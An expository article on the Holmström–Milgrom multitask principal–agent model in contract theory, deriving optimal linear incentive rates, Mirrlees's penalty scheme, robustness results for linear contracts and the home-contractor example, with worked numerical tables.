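# Multitask incentive contracts with risk-averse agents: the Holmström–Milgrom model and its use for delegation to AI

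## One task, noisy output and linear pay

The multitask principal–agent model belongs to contract theory, the branch of economics that studies how agreements can align people whose interests differ. In the model, an agent does work for a principal, who cannot observe the agent's effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, used it to explain why so many employers pay fixed wages even where they could measure output, and how employers should group tasks into jobs. Researchers have since applied the model to AI systems and to the firms that sell those systems' work. The multitask model extends an older single-task model that already contains most of its elements.

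### Insuring the agent and motivating it

The owner of a furniture shop hires a salesperson and leaves her alone on the floor. At the end of the month he sees the takings but not how hard she worked, and the takings also depend on things she can't control, such as the weather or a new housing estate nearby. If he pays a flat wage, she is protected from bad luck but has no financial reason to try to persuade a hesitant customer. Paying her only by commission gives her that reason, but it also exposes her income to changes in sales that have nothing to do with her effort.

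Economists call the owner's problem moral hazard. The owner cannot observe the agent's effort, so the agent chooses how hard to work according to its own interests. The takings are a performance measure, which is an observable but noisy signal of effort that pay can depend on.

Georgiadis (2022), in *Contracting with Moral Hazard*, sets out the standard form of the problem. The principal chooses a pay rule and a level of effort to maximise expected output minus expected pay, under two constraints. The incentive constraint requires that the agent would choose that effort under the pay rule. The participation constraint requires that the agent be at least as well off accepting the contract as refusing it. Without the incentive constraint, the principal would offer constant pay and bear all the risk, because the agent dislikes risk and the principal is indifferent to it. But constant pay gives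 the agent no reason to exert effort, and any departure from it puts risk on the agent.

Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), lists three cases in which the conflict disappears. If output contains no randomness, the principal can pay a wage when output reaches the agreed level and nothing otherwise. If the agent is risk neutral, the principal can in effect rent out the job by letting the agent keep all the output in return for a fixed fee. If bad luck can reduce output only so far, so that an agent who works properly always produces at least some known amount, any lower output proves slacking. A harsh enough punishment for such output then deters slacking, and a diligent agent never suffers it.

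### The best commission rate

Let the agent choose effort t at a personal cost C(t), counted in money and rising ever more steeply. Measured output is

x = t + ε,

where the noise ε has a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ². Effort is worth B(t) to the principal in expectation. Pay follows a linear contract, a fixed sum plus a constant rate times the performance measure:

w = αx + β.

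The rate α is the incentive strength. In the shop it is the commission, and β is the basic wage.

The agent has exponential utility, u = −e^(−r(w − C(t))). The coefficient r measures risk aversion and does not change with wealth, so the agent would give up the same sum to avoid a given gamble whether it was rich or poor. Exponential utility also makes normally distributed pay easy to value. If a sum of money Y has a normal distribution with mean m and variance v, the expected value of −e^(−rY) is −e^(−r(m − rv/2)). The agent therefore values Y as much as a sure payment of m − rv/2, which is called the certainty equivalent of Y.

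Pay net of effort cost has mean αt + β − C(t). Only the part αε is random, so its variance is α²σ². Hence, as Holmstrom and Milgrom have it for the general case,

CE = αt + β − C(t) − ½rα²σ².

The last term is the risk premium, the amount by which expected net pay exceeds the certainty equivalent. It grows with the square of the commission rate, so doubling the rate quadruples the premium.

The agent picks t to maximise this expression. Neither β nor the risk premium depends on t, so the agent works until its marginal cost, C′(t), equals the commission rate, α.

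The principal gets B(t) − αt − β. Adding the two parties' positions together gives

B(t) − C(t) − ½rα²σ²,

from which the fixed sum β has dropped out. It only divides the total between them. The principal therefore does best to make the total as large as possible and then to lower β until the participation constraint just holds. One consequence is easy to miss. The risk falls on the agent, but the principal pays for it, because a riskier contract needs a higher β before anyone will sign it.

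What remains is to choose α. Raising it slightly raises effort by 1/C″, where C″ is the curvature of the cost function, that is, how fast marginal cost climbs. Each extra unit of effort adds B′ − C′ to the total, and C′ equals α. The extra risk premium is rασ². Setting gain against loss gives (B′ − α)/C″ = rασ², or

α = B′ / (1 + rC″σ²).

The commission rate is lower when the agent is more risk averse, when the measure is noisier, and when C″ is larger. A large C″ means that the agent responds little to a higher commission, so the principal would have to compensate the agent for bearing more risk and get little extra effort in return.

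As an example, let B(t) = t and C(t) = t²/2, so that B′ = C″ = 1, and suppose that the agent's outside option is worth zero.

| rσ² | Incentive strength α | Effort | Fixed pay β | Risk premium | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.1 |

With no risk, the agent keeps everything it produces and pays the principal a fixed 0.5, as in the rental arrangement. At rσ² = 4, the commission falls to a fifth, and more than half of expected pay is fixed. Full commission at rσ² = 4 would still induce one unit of effort, worth 0.5 net of its cost, but it would carry a risk premium of 2, so the parties would be better off with no contract.

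The formula holds only where the best contract induces some effort. Suppose that even the first minute of work is unpleasant, so that C′(0) is above zero. Then the agent will make no effort unless the commission rate exceeds C′(0), and Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that the risk premium therefore starts at ½r[C′(0)]²σ² rather than at zero. Because incentive pay has this fixed cost, the principal may do better to offer none for a task of small value.

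### Mirrlees's penalty

The analysis so far assumes that pay is linear in output and finds the best slope. The model as it stands gives no reason for that assumption, as James Mirrlees showed in a 1975 paper, published only in 1999, that used the same set-up of effort plus normal noise.

Holmström explains the result with an agent who can choose only high or low effort. Write f_H(x) and f_L(x) for the probability densities of output under each, and s(x) for pay. If the principal wants high effort, and effort cost enters separately from the utility of pay, the best pay rule satisfies

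1/u′(s(x)) = λ + μ[1 − f_L(x)/f_H(x)],

where λ and μ are positive numbers that reflect how tightly the participation and incentive constraints bind. Pay goes up where output is more typical of hard work and down where it is more typical of slacking, and the ratio of the two densities governs by how much. The principal already knows which effort the contract will induce, so there is nothing to find out, yet the best pay rule has the form of a statistical test.

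With normal noise, the ratio f_L/f_H grows without bound as output falls. For very low x, the right-hand side is therefore negative while the left-hand side must be positive, so no pay rule satisfies the condition. Mirrlees proved that this happens because the principal can get as close as it likes to the ideal outcome of full effort with no risk cost, but can never reach it. The principal does this by paying a fixed wage and imposing a severe penalty if output falls below some very low cut-off.

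Suppose that mean output is 1 under high effort and 0 under low effort, and that the noise has variance 1. With the cut-off at −3, a hard-working agent falls below it about 3 times in 100,000, and a slacking agent about 135 times in 100,000. To deter slacking, the penalty must reduce the agent's utility by about 760 times as much as the extra effort does. The diligent agent suffers it so rarely that its expected loss is only 2.4% of the disutility of the extra effort. If the cut-off is moved down to −5, the penalty has to be about 3.5 million times that disutility, but the expected loss drops to roughly a third of one per cent of it. With a low enough cut-off, the agent still works hard and its expected loss from the penalty is close to zero. In the shop, this contract would be a steady salary with a ruinous fine for a month so bad that a diligent salesperson would almost never have one.

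Holmström calls this scheme extremely unrealistic but does not dismiss it, because effort plus normal noise is about as natural an example as the theory has. If the best contract in that example is absurd, some assumption is wrong. Several assumptions are doubtful. The penalty has to be able to grow without limit, so a floor under pay rules the scheme out. The principal also has to know the exact shape of the distribution in a region where it will almost never see an observation. Holmström and Milgrom questioned a different assumption, that the agent chooses a single level of effort once and then waits, while the principal can fine-tune pay to every possible value of output.

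### An agent who watches its results

A real salesperson sees her sales accumulate. If she is paid a lump-sum bonus for reaching a monthly target, she knows roughly where she stands by the 25th. If she has already reached the target or is hopelessly short of it, further work that month earns her nothing, and she may hold back customers until the first of the next month to get a head start on the next bonus. Mirrlees's penalty has a similar problem, because an agent who can see that output is nowhere near the cut-off can coast for most of the month. Under a constant commission, the next sale earns her the same amount however much she has already sold.

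Holmstrom and Milgrom (1987), in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, turned this into a theorem. In their simplest version, the agent works for many short periods. In each period it chooses its effort after seeing everything that has happened so far, then makes one sale or none. The principal pays at the end and can base the payment on the whole record, including the order of periods with and without a sale.

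The argument relies on exponential utility, under which past earnings don't affect how the agent ranks plans for the remaining days. If the agent has earned A so far and will earn Y from now on, both net of the cost of effort, its utility is −e^(−r(A + Y)), which equals e^(−rA) times −e^(−rY). The first factor is positive and the agent can no longer change it, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Past luck doesn't affect the principal's choices either, because the principal is risk neutral. If effort also has the same cost and the same effect every day, the two face the same problem each day, and the same contract is always best, with a base amount plus a bonus if there is a sale. Making today's bonus depend on last week's sales would add risk without revealing anything more about today's effort. Total pay over all the days is therefore a constant plus the bonus times the number of sales.

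As the periods shrink, cumulative output becomes a Brownian motion, a continuous path that jitters at random around a trend. The agent sets the trend, or drift, at every instant and sees the path as it goes. Under the best contract, the agent keeps the drift constant and pay is a linear function of the path's end point. The end point has a normal distribution whose mean is the agent's effort, as in x = t + ε, but the principal now loses nothing by using only linear contracts. In their 1991 paper, Holmstrom and Milgrom described the one-task model as making two doubtful assumptions, that pay is linear and that the agent chooses its effort once and for all. In this setting the two are "exactly offsetting", meaning that the simple problem with both assumptions has the same solution as the richer problem with neither.

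The theorem needs quite a lot, though. Edmans and Gabaix, in *A Primer on Tractable Incentive Contracts*, give the short list as exponential utility, an effort cost in money, Gaussian noise and continuous time. Spelled out, with the conditions that Hellwig and Schmidt (2001), in *Discrete-Time Approximations of the Holmström-Milgrom Brownian-Motion Model of Intertemporal Incentive Provision*, make explicit, the assumptions are these:

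- The agent has constant absolute risk aversion, so past earnings do not alter how it feels about further risk.
- Effort costs the agent money, or something that it trades off against money at a fixed rate.
- The technology is stationary: a given effort has the same cost and the same effect at every date.
- The agent controls the drift of output and has no influence on its variance.
- In the continuous version the noise is Brownian, and the agent observes results and can respond at once.

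Hellwig and Schmidt also found that the theorem proves less than people tend to cite it for. Suppose the salesperson can have three kinds of day: no sale, a stool sold, or a wardrobe sold. The argument about identical days fixes an amount for each kind of day, so total pay is linear in the number of days of each kind, but the three amounts need not be proportional to profit. In their example, two periods with a profit of one each need not earn the same pay as a period with zero followed by a period with two, although the total profit is the same. (With only two possible outcomes a day, the problem does not arise, since any two points lie on a line.) To get pay that is linear in profit itself, the 1987 paper assumes that the principal can observe only aggregate profit, and it proves the result only in continuous time. In discrete time, a principal who watches the running total can subtract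 yesterday's figure from today's and work out what kind of day it was. Hellwig and Schmidt solved this problem by assuming that the principal sees only the final total and that the agent can destroy profits unnoticed. A contract linear in profit is then approximately optimal when the periods are short.

They also observe that in the discrete models, and in the continuous model where the principal sees everything, the proof that linear pay is optimal relies on exponential utility and stationarity, not on the agent's ability to manipulate information. Linear pay is usually explained as a defense against gaming, and the 1987 abstract itself attributes linearity partly to the agent's ability to exploit complicated pay rules. The gaming explanation is a sound warning about targets and quotas, but it doesn't prove that linear pay is optimal.

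In models of other kinds of flexible agent, too, whether more freedom leads to linear pay depends on what the agent is free to do. In a survey of such models, Georgiadis reports that a bonus contract with two levels of pay is optimal when the agent controls both the mean and the spread of its output, and that linear pay is optimal when the agent can freely add noise that leaves the mean unchanged.

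Holmstrom and Milgrom thought the model best suited to pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, in work where profit builds up from steady effort, and so to piece rates and commissions. They added that they would apply it beyond these cases because it was so easy to work with, and most later users have done the same.

### Linear pay for a principal who knows little

In a newer line of argument, the principal knows only part of the situation and chooses the contract with the best worst case.

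Gabriel Carroll's *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (2015) contains the founding result. The principal knows some of the agent's possible actions, with their costs and effects on output, but the agent may have others unknown to the principal. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) states the theorem for a risk-neutral principal and agent under limited liability, which means payments cannot be negative. A linear contract, which here pays the agent a share α of output and no fixed wage, then gives the principal the highest guaranteed payoff.

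To derive the guarantee, suppose that the principal knows of one action with expected output R₀ and cost c₀. The agent could take that action, so whatever it does must earn it at least αR₀ − c₀ after costs. Its expected pay is αR, where R is the expected output of the action it chooses, and its costs are not negative, so αR ≥ αR₀ − c₀, and therefore R ≥ R₀ − c₀/α. The principal keeps 1 − α of that output, so the agent does well only if the principal does too. Under a contract of another shape, the agent may do well when the principal does not.

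Dütting and colleagues give an example in which output is worth 0, 1 or 7. The agent can do nothing for free, make an effort costing 1 that yields 1 or 7 with equal chances, or make an effort costing 2 that yields 7 five times in six and 1 otherwise. If the principal knows all this, the best contract pays 3 when output is 7 and nothing otherwise, which leaves the principal 3.5 on average. The best linear contract, for instance a half share, leaves 3. Now suppose the agent also has a costless trick, unknown to the principal, that yields 7 slightly more than one time in six and 0 otherwise. Under the bonus of 3, the agent prefers the trick, and the principal's average falls to about 0.67. Under the half share, the agent still prefers the known efforts, and no unknown action can push the principal's average below 1. The half share therefore leaves the principal 0.5 less when all actions are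 known, but its worst case is about a third of a unit better than the bonus contract's.

The loss from linear pay can be far larger. According to the same paper, with n actions the optimal contract can earn the principal up to n times as much as the best linear contract. Gaps that large require many actions and a wide spread in both rewards and costs.

In a second version, the principal knows every action and its average result, but not how results vary around that average. Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen proved in 2019 that linear contracts are again best in the worst case when there is one measure of output. In April 2026, Zuo's *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* extended this result to an agent with several tasks and a separate signal for each, as in the multitask model.

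With one task, the proof is short. Any pay rule can be compared with the straight line joining its pay at the lowest possible output to its pay at the highest. For each effort level, there is a distribution with the right mean that puts all its weight on those two outputs, and under it the rule and the line give the same expected pay. Expected pay under the line depends only on mean output, so the line does equally well under every other distribution with that mean. The original rule's worst case therefore cannot be better than the line's.

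With several tasks, there is no pair of end points to join, so Zuo uses a surface instead. Its height at each combination of efforts is the most that the original rule could pay on average under any distribution with the known means. The surface is concave and never falls below the rule. At the efforts where it is highest above the agent's cost, a plane touches it from above, with slopes equal to the agent's marginal costs. Read as a contract that pays a fixed sum plus one rate per signal, the plane leads the agent to choose exactly those efforts. Zuo then constructs a distribution that, at those efforts, produces only signals for which the plane and the original rule pay the same. Under this distribution, the rule does no better than the plane, whose payoff is the same under every distribution. Finally, Zuo drops the fixed sum, which doesn't change the agent's incentives and costs the principal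 nothing.

The theorem assumes that the principal knows the average signal for every effort level, the agent's cost is strictly convex and pay is never negative. The proof also depends on the agent being risk-neutral. A risk-averse agent would care about the spread of its pay as well as the average, so even a linear contract would be worth different amounts to it under different distributions with the same average.

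Neither robustness result contains a risk premium. In the earlier model the principal would rent out the job to a risk-neutral agent, but here limited liability prevents her from charging the fee of 0.5 in the first row of the table. She therefore trades off effort against the money she must leave with the agent, rather than against insurance. These arguments support linear pay with less knowledge than the 1987 theorem requires, but they don't support the formula α = B′/(1 + rC″σ²), in which noise lowers the rate only because the agent dislikes risk. Holmström thought Carroll's paper especially elegant and the older model still easier to work with. The claim that a noisier measure calls for a weaker incentive still depends on the 1987 assumptions, including an agent with a stable and positive r.

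## Several tasks: how pay for one changes effort on the others

Holmström and Milgrom introduced their 1991 model with a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected such pay to make teachers work harder and take more interest in how their students did. Opponents expected teachers to drill the basic skills that standardised exams cover and neglect whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity, creative thinking, and speaking and writing well. They thought a fixed wage was better than basing pay on the few things a test can measure. In 1989 a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, went further than drilling and gave her geography students answers to the statewide basic-skills tests to improve her own performance rating.

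In the one-task model, the supporters are right, apart from the cost of risk, because the teacher has no other task to neglect. When her job has two tasks, pay for one also affects how she divides her attention between them.

### The general formula

The agent now chooses a list of efforts t = (t₁, …, tₙ), one for each task, at a cost C(t) that depends on all of them together. The principal's expected benefit is B(t). Each task has its own signal, xᵢ = tᵢ + εᵢ, and the errors have a joint normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. The diagonal of Σ holds the noise variance of each measure. The other entries show how far the errors move together, as when one badly set exam lowers scores in two subjects. Pay is

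w = α₁x₁ + … + αₙxₙ + β, or αᵀx + β for short,

so α is now a list of rates.

Linear pay has the same justification as before. Holmström notes that the agent in the 1987 paper could already control the drift of several Brownian paths at once, and that the best contract was linear in all of them.

The variance of pay is αᵀΣα. For two tasks with independent errors that is α₁²σ₁² + α₂²σ₂². The agent's certainty equivalent is therefore αᵀt + β − C(t) − ½rαᵀΣα, and the joint surplus of the two parties is

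B(t) − C(t) − ½rαᵀΣα.

As with one task, the fixed sum β does not affect the agent's choice of effort. The agent works on each task until its marginal cost equals its pay rate, so αᵢ = Cᵢ, where Cᵢ is the partial derivative of cost with respect to effort on task i. The second derivative C₁₂ is the amount by which one more unit of effort on task 2 raises the marginal cost of task 1. When C₁₂ is positive, the tasks are cost substitutes. For instance, a teacher who spends the evening preparing drill sheets has less energy for reading essays.

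To find the best rates, suppose that the principal wants slightly more effort on task 1 and the same effort as before on task 2. For each extra unit, the marginal cost of task 1 rises by C₁₁, so α₁ must rise by that much. The marginal cost of task 2 rises by C₁₂, so α₂ must go up too, or the agent will cut back on task 2. The extra unit brings the principal B₁ and costs the agent C₁, which equals α₁. The higher rates add to the risk premium, by r(C₁₁σ₁²α₁ + C₁₂σ₂²α₂) if the errors are independent. At the best contract the gain and the added risk premium are equal, and the same holds for task 2:

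B₁ − α₁ = r(C₁₁σ₁²α₁ + C₁₂σ₂²α₂)

B₂ − α₂ = r(C₁₂σ₁²α₁ + C₂₂σ₂²α₂)

In matrix form both lines, and their counterparts for any number of tasks, read B′ − α = r[Cᵢⱼ]Σα. Here B′ is the list of marginal benefits and [Cᵢⱼ] the table of second derivatives of cost. Solving for α gives

α = (I + r[Cᵢⱼ]Σ)⁻¹B′,

where I is the identity matrix, which plays the part of the number 1. This is the one-task formula, α = B′/(1 + rC″σ²), with matrices in place of numbers. B′ is the list of rates the principal would choose if risk cost nothing. The matrix r[Cᵢⱼ]Σ combines the three things that pull the rates away from B′: the agent's dislike of risk, the noise in the measures, and the changes in all the rates that a little more effort on one task requires. If the errors are independent and every C₁₂-type term is zero, the formula splits into separate one-task formulas, and the principal can set each rate as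 if the other tasks did not exist.

This formula includes interactions between tasks in the agent's cost but not in the principal's benefit. The agent compares pay with cost, so only the shape of C determines how its efforts respond to the rates. The principal's benefit matters only through B₁ and B₂, the values of the last unit of each effort. A school may value arithmetic more in students who can also reason. This affects B₁ and B₂ at the efforts the school ends up with, but a teacher paid on test scores has no reason to respond to it.

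A single example can carry most of what follows. Let

C = ½(t₁² + t₂²) + k·t₁·t₂ − (t₁ + t₂),

with B = t₁ + t₂, so that B₁ = B₂ = 1, and let rσ₁² = 1. Then C₁₁ = C₂₂ = 1 and C₁₂ = k. A positive k makes the tasks substitutes, and a negative k makes each one easier when the agent does more of the other. Because of the last term in C, the agent enjoys the first stretch of work. With k = 0.5, the best rates depend as follows on the noise in the measure of task 2:

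| rσ₂² | Rate on task 1 | Rate on task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| No measure of task 2 | 0.29 | none |

The rate on task 1 falls from 0.50 to 0.29 as the measure of task 2 gets worse, even though the measure of task 1 is the same in every row. Holmstrom and Milgrom think this dependence is a large part of why incentive clauses are so much rarer than one-task theories predict.

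In the top row, the principal pays only 0.75 for a unit of task 2, even though it can measure the task perfectly and a unit is worth 1. Holmström explains such cases with a salesperson whose sales the firm can count exactly, but whose effect on its reputation it can judge only from patchy customer feedback. If the firm pays her the full value of each sale, the last sale is worth just enough to compensate her for the effort of making it, so she and the firm together lose nothing if she doesn't make it. A small cut in the commission therefore loses almost no value on sales, and it shifts some of her attention to the firm's reputation, where another hour of work is worth more than it would take to compensate her for it. A principal can thus encourage a badly measured task either by paying for the poor measure or by paying less for the tasks that compete with it.

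### A task that nobody can measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that there is no measure of higher-order thinking skills, so the principal can encourage effort on them only by cutting pay for the competing task. In the formula, σ₂² is infinite and α₂ is zero. The agent still puts some effort into task 2, up to the point where another unit would stop being pleasant (C₂ = 0).

As before, we can find the best α₁ by considering a small change in which the principal raises α₁ enough to get one more unit of effort on task 1.

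1. The marginal cost of task 2 would rise by C₁₂. The agent brings it back to zero by changing t₂ by −C₁₂/C₂₂, which is a reduction if the tasks are substitutes.
2. The two parties gain B₁ − α₁ on task 1. On task 2 they lose B₂C₁₂/C₂₂, because the last unit there cost the agent nothing and was worth B₂.
3. The marginal cost of task 1 rises by C₁₁ because of the extra effort and falls by C₁₂²/C₂₂ because the agent is doing less (or, with complements, more) of task 2. The rate α₁ therefore has to rise by C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂, and the risk premium rises by rσ²α₁ times that amount. (With only one measure left, σ² needs no subscript.)

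Equating gain and loss gives

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

The numerator is the value of a unit of effort on task 1 minus the value of the effort it displaces from task 2. The term C₁₂²/C₂₂ in the denominator reflects that effort on task 1 responds more to pay than it would if effort on task 2 stayed fixed, which by itself would raise the rate slightly. In the example, the formula reduces to α₁ = (1 − k)/(2 − k²).

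| k | Best α₁ | t₁ and t₂ under a fixed wage | t₁ and t₂ at the best rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.86 | 2.00 and 2.00 | 3.14 and 2.57 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 and 1.00 | 1.50 and 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.67 and 0.67 | 1.05 and 0.48 |

At k = 0 the answer is the one-task rate. In this model, then, the dispute about teachers depends on the sign of C₁₂. If teaching the basics well makes it easier to teach reasoning, a school should pay more for test scores than the one-task formula gives, and both kinds of teaching increase. The opponents' prediction requires the two to compete for the teacher's time or energy. That seems likely for a teacher with a fixed number of lessons, but the theory does not imply it.

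For k = 0.5, here is what different rates do:

| α₁ | t₁ | t₂ | Risk premium | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 0.29 | 1.05 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 2.10 |
| 0.50 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 2.04 |
| 1.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

A principal who considered only the measured task would set a rate of 0.50 and lose more than half of the surplus that incentive pay could have added. At rates above about 0.57, the two parties would do better with a fixed wage. If the principal pays the full value of task 1, the agent does no work on task 2. Even the best rate adds less than 5% to the surplus under a fixed wage, so if testing the students and administering the bonus cost more than that gain, the school would do better without them.

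### No reward for a perfectly measured task

Noise is still part of that example, and one might suspect that it accounts for the low rate. So let the measure of task 1 be exact, σ² = 0, keep k at 0.5, and let a unit of task 2 be worth 2 instead of 1. The formula gives

α₁ = 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.

Each extra unit of task 1 is worth 1 and displaces half a unit of task 2, and that half unit is also worth 1. While the agent does both tasks, the total value of its work, t₁ + 2t₂, is therefore 2 at every rate. A bonus adds no value and moves the agent away from the mix of tasks it finds least burdensome, so the joint surplus falls from 2.67 with a fixed wage to 2.50 with a rate of 0.50. Paying for task 1 is a mistake here even though the agent bears no risk, the principal sees exactly how much of task 1 it has done, and more of task 1 is valuable.

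If task 2 is worth still more, the best rate turns negative. At B₂ = 3 it is −0.5, which would mean fining teachers whose students do well in arithmetic. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that this can happen even though the principal wants more of both tasks, and that an agent can often make a measure look worse without extra effort. A teacher facing such a fine could tell the class to leave half the test blank. If the agent can do this, a negative rate achieves nothing useful, so the best rate is zero for every B₂ of 2 or more, not only at B₂ = 2.

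### Effort that can go anywhere

For most of their paper, Holmstrom and Milgrom treat attention as a single input that the agent can spend on any task, so cost depends only on the total, C(t₁ + t₂). The tasks are then perfect substitutes. In the example, this is the case k = 1, where C = ½(t₁ + t₂)² − (t₁ + t₂).

The marginal cost of an hour is now the same wherever the agent spends it. If one task earns slightly more per hour than the other, the agent spends all its time on that task. It divides its time between them only if α₁ = α₂, and then it doesn't care how. By assumption, an indifferent agent follows the principal's wishes.

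Equal rates mean that the better measure has to carry the handicap of the worse one. If the errors are independent and the principal picks the split that makes the last hour worth the same amount B′ on either task, the common rate is

α = B′ / (1 + rC″(σ₁² + σ₂²)).

Suppose the principal can measure one task exactly, a second task has rσ₂² = 4, and B′ = C″ = 1. If the first task were the only one, its optimal pay rate would be 1. With both tasks, the optimal rate is 0.2 for each. If the second task can't be measured at all, the optimal rate is zero for both.

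All of this assumes that the principal wants both tasks done, but in the example, with k = 1 and B = t₁ + t₂, the principal does better if the agent drops task 2. A fixed wage gives a surplus of 1.5. A rate of 0.50 on task 1 makes the agent abandon task 2 and raises its total effort from 1 to 1.5, which gives a surplus of 1.75 after the risk premium. An hour on task 1 is worth as much as an hour on task 2, so the principal loses nothing by giving up the task that nobody can measure. Dropping task 2 is also better at k = 0.9, where the formula gives a rate of 0.08 and a surplus of 1.60. The formula finds the best contract under which the agent does some of each task, so a contract that gives up one task may be better.

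The formula leaves out interactions between tasks in the principal's benefit, B, but those interactions determine whether it applies. Holmström notes that B must be nonlinear for attention to quality to be essential. If B is instead 2√(t₁t₂), the marginal values are still 1 each when the agent splits its time evenly, but the work is worthless if either task is left undone. A fixed wage still gives a surplus of 1.5. With a reward for task 1 alone, however small, the agent does nothing on task 2, and the surplus drops below 0.5.

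### The home contractor

That drop is the idea behind the paper's first proposition. Holmstrom and Milgrom were puzzled that home remodelling contracts so rarely reward finishing on time, although delays are frequent and can badly disrupt a household. Such clauses are common in commercial construction, so it is evidently possible to write them. They explain the difference by how well the rest of the job can be measured. Commercial building is more standardised, and its buyers can specify and check quality. A homeowner also wants courtesy, attention to detail and helpful advice, but has no way to measure them.

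Let t₁ be the attention the contractor gives to finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure with or without error, and t₂ the attention to everything unmeasured. (The paper numbers them the other way round.) The contractor's cost depends only on total attention, falling until the total reaches some t̄ > 0 and rising after that. The homeowner's benefit B(t₁, t₂) increases with both kinds of attention, but B(t₁, 0) = 0 because a job done with no care is worthless however early it ends. According to the proposition, the best linear contract is then a fixed wage.

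- *A fixed wage, α = 0.* The contractor works the total it likes best, t̄, and is indifferent about the split. The homeowner asks for the best split and gets a positive benefit. The contractor bears no risk, so the surplus is B(t₁, t̄ − t₁) − C(t̄).
- *A reward for speed, α > 0.* Any hour spent on care could have earned something if spent on speed, so the contractor sets t₂ = 0 and the benefit is zero. The surplus is minus the cost of effort, minus a risk premium. No total costs less than t̄, so this is at most −C(t̄), which is less than under the fixed wage.
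- *A penalty for speed, α < 0.* The contractor gives no attention to speed and works t̄ on care. The homeowner could have had the same work under a fixed wage by asking for it, without any risk premium, and could probably have had a better split.

Risk aversion only adds to the cost of the two alternatives in this argument, so the fixed wage is still best when r is zero. This is surprising after the one-task model, where a risk-neutral agent could rent the job and keep all the output. Here the output is a pleasant kitchen in somebody else's house, so the contractor cannot take it as payment, and the homeowner has no signal of its value on which to base pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom stress that the principal's benefit need not be observable in their model.

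Holmström and Milgrom apply the same reasoning elsewhere. Piece rates are fairly rare in manufacturing, and firms that use them tend to watch quality closely. When people divide their time between their own projects and a team's work, and nobody can tell who contributed what to the team, a bonus for individual projects draws effort away from the team. These observations fit the model, but other explanations may fit them too. Holmström and Milgrom themselves offer another explanation for the missing clause about completion dates: homeowners keep changing the design during the work, and each change would void an agreed date.

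The proposition also depends on strong assumptions. The optimal rate is exactly zero here because hours are fully interchangeable; at k = 0.5 in the example, a small reward still did some good. The fixed wage also works so well only because the contractor doesn't care how it splits its hours between the tasks. If it has another client waiting and would slightly rather finish early, it will neglect care even without a bonus, and the homeowner can't use the contract to prevent this. Under weaker assumptions, incentives on the measured task should still be lower than the one-task formula implies, and even lower when the unmeasured task is essential and competes closely for the agent's time.

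### Work that needs no incentive

Each of these results requires an agent that does some work without incentive pay. In the example, this follows from the term −(t₁ + t₂), and in the proposition, from the assumption that t̄ is above zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a worker who enjoys working up to some limit and needs incentives only beyond it.

Most principal–agent models leave out the effort an agent would choose to make without incentive pay. In Zuo's model, for example, effort is costly from the first unit, so an agent on a fixed wage would make none. The omission is harmless when there is only one task. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), the background paper to the prize that Holmström shared with Oliver Hart, notes that a worker may prefer some effort to complete idleness. Such a worker never does less than the preferred amount, so the analysis can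 start from there and proceed as usual. With several tasks, the preferred amount matters a good deal because it may be the only effort the worker puts into a task that nobody can measure.

Acemoglu (2024) states in *Career Concerns and Multitasking*, a set of lecture slides from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that if any effort on the unmeasured task has a positive marginal cost, the agent does none of it and the principal cannot induce any. If the marginal cost is negative at zero effort, the agent does some, and stronger pay for a competing task reduces it.

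These results depend on the agent's liking for work, which the term −(t₁ + t₂) represents in the example. Without that term, and with k = 0.5, the agent ignores task 2 at every positive rate on task 1 and does nothing for a fixed wage. The best rate on task 1 returns to 0.50 because there is no effort on task 2 to protect, and the surplus falls to 0.25, as in the one-task model at rσ² = 1. (Complements are an exception. At k = −0.5, an agent with no liking for work still does half a unit of task 2 for every unit of task 1, because work on task 1 makes task 2 agreeable.) Opponents of test-based pay must therefore assume that teachers would teach children to reason without any reward for it. If teachers instead do as little as they can get away with, a fixed wage should not be expected to achieve much either.

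An agent may be willing to work without incentive pay because it enjoys the work. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences also suggests that the agent's minimum effort may be the least it can do without being caught shirking. This second explanation is less convincing for a task that leaves no trace than for one a supervisor can at least glance at. The agent may also care about exactly what the principal cares about, which Holmstrom and Milgrom write as B = −C. In that case, a contract with no incentive pay produces the ideal result.

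### What risk aversion contributes

If r is zero, the general formula reduces to α = B′. Provided every task has a measure, each is paid at its full marginal value, however the tasks interact in the agent's cost and however noisy the measures are. In the earlier table, where the noise in the measure of task 2 varied, both rates would be 1 in every row but the last. A risk-neutral agent doesn't mind if its pay depends on a noisy measure, as long as the measure is right on average, so only the complete lack of a measure does harm. With a risk-averse agent, the amount of noise matters too, and each increase in noise on one task weakens the incentives for the tasks that compete with it.

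When one task can't be measured, much of the problem remains even if the agent is risk-neutral. At k = 0.5, with both tasks worth 1 per unit, a risk-neutral agent should get a rate of 0.50 on task 1, and a risk-averse one with rσ² = 1 should get 0.29. If the principal could observe both efforts and pay for them directly, the surplus would be 2.67. Without a measure of task 2, it falls to 2.17 for a risk-neutral agent, and risk aversion lowers it by a further 0.07. Risk aversion therefore has a large effect on the rate in this example but a small one on the surplus, though other numbers would divide the loss differently.

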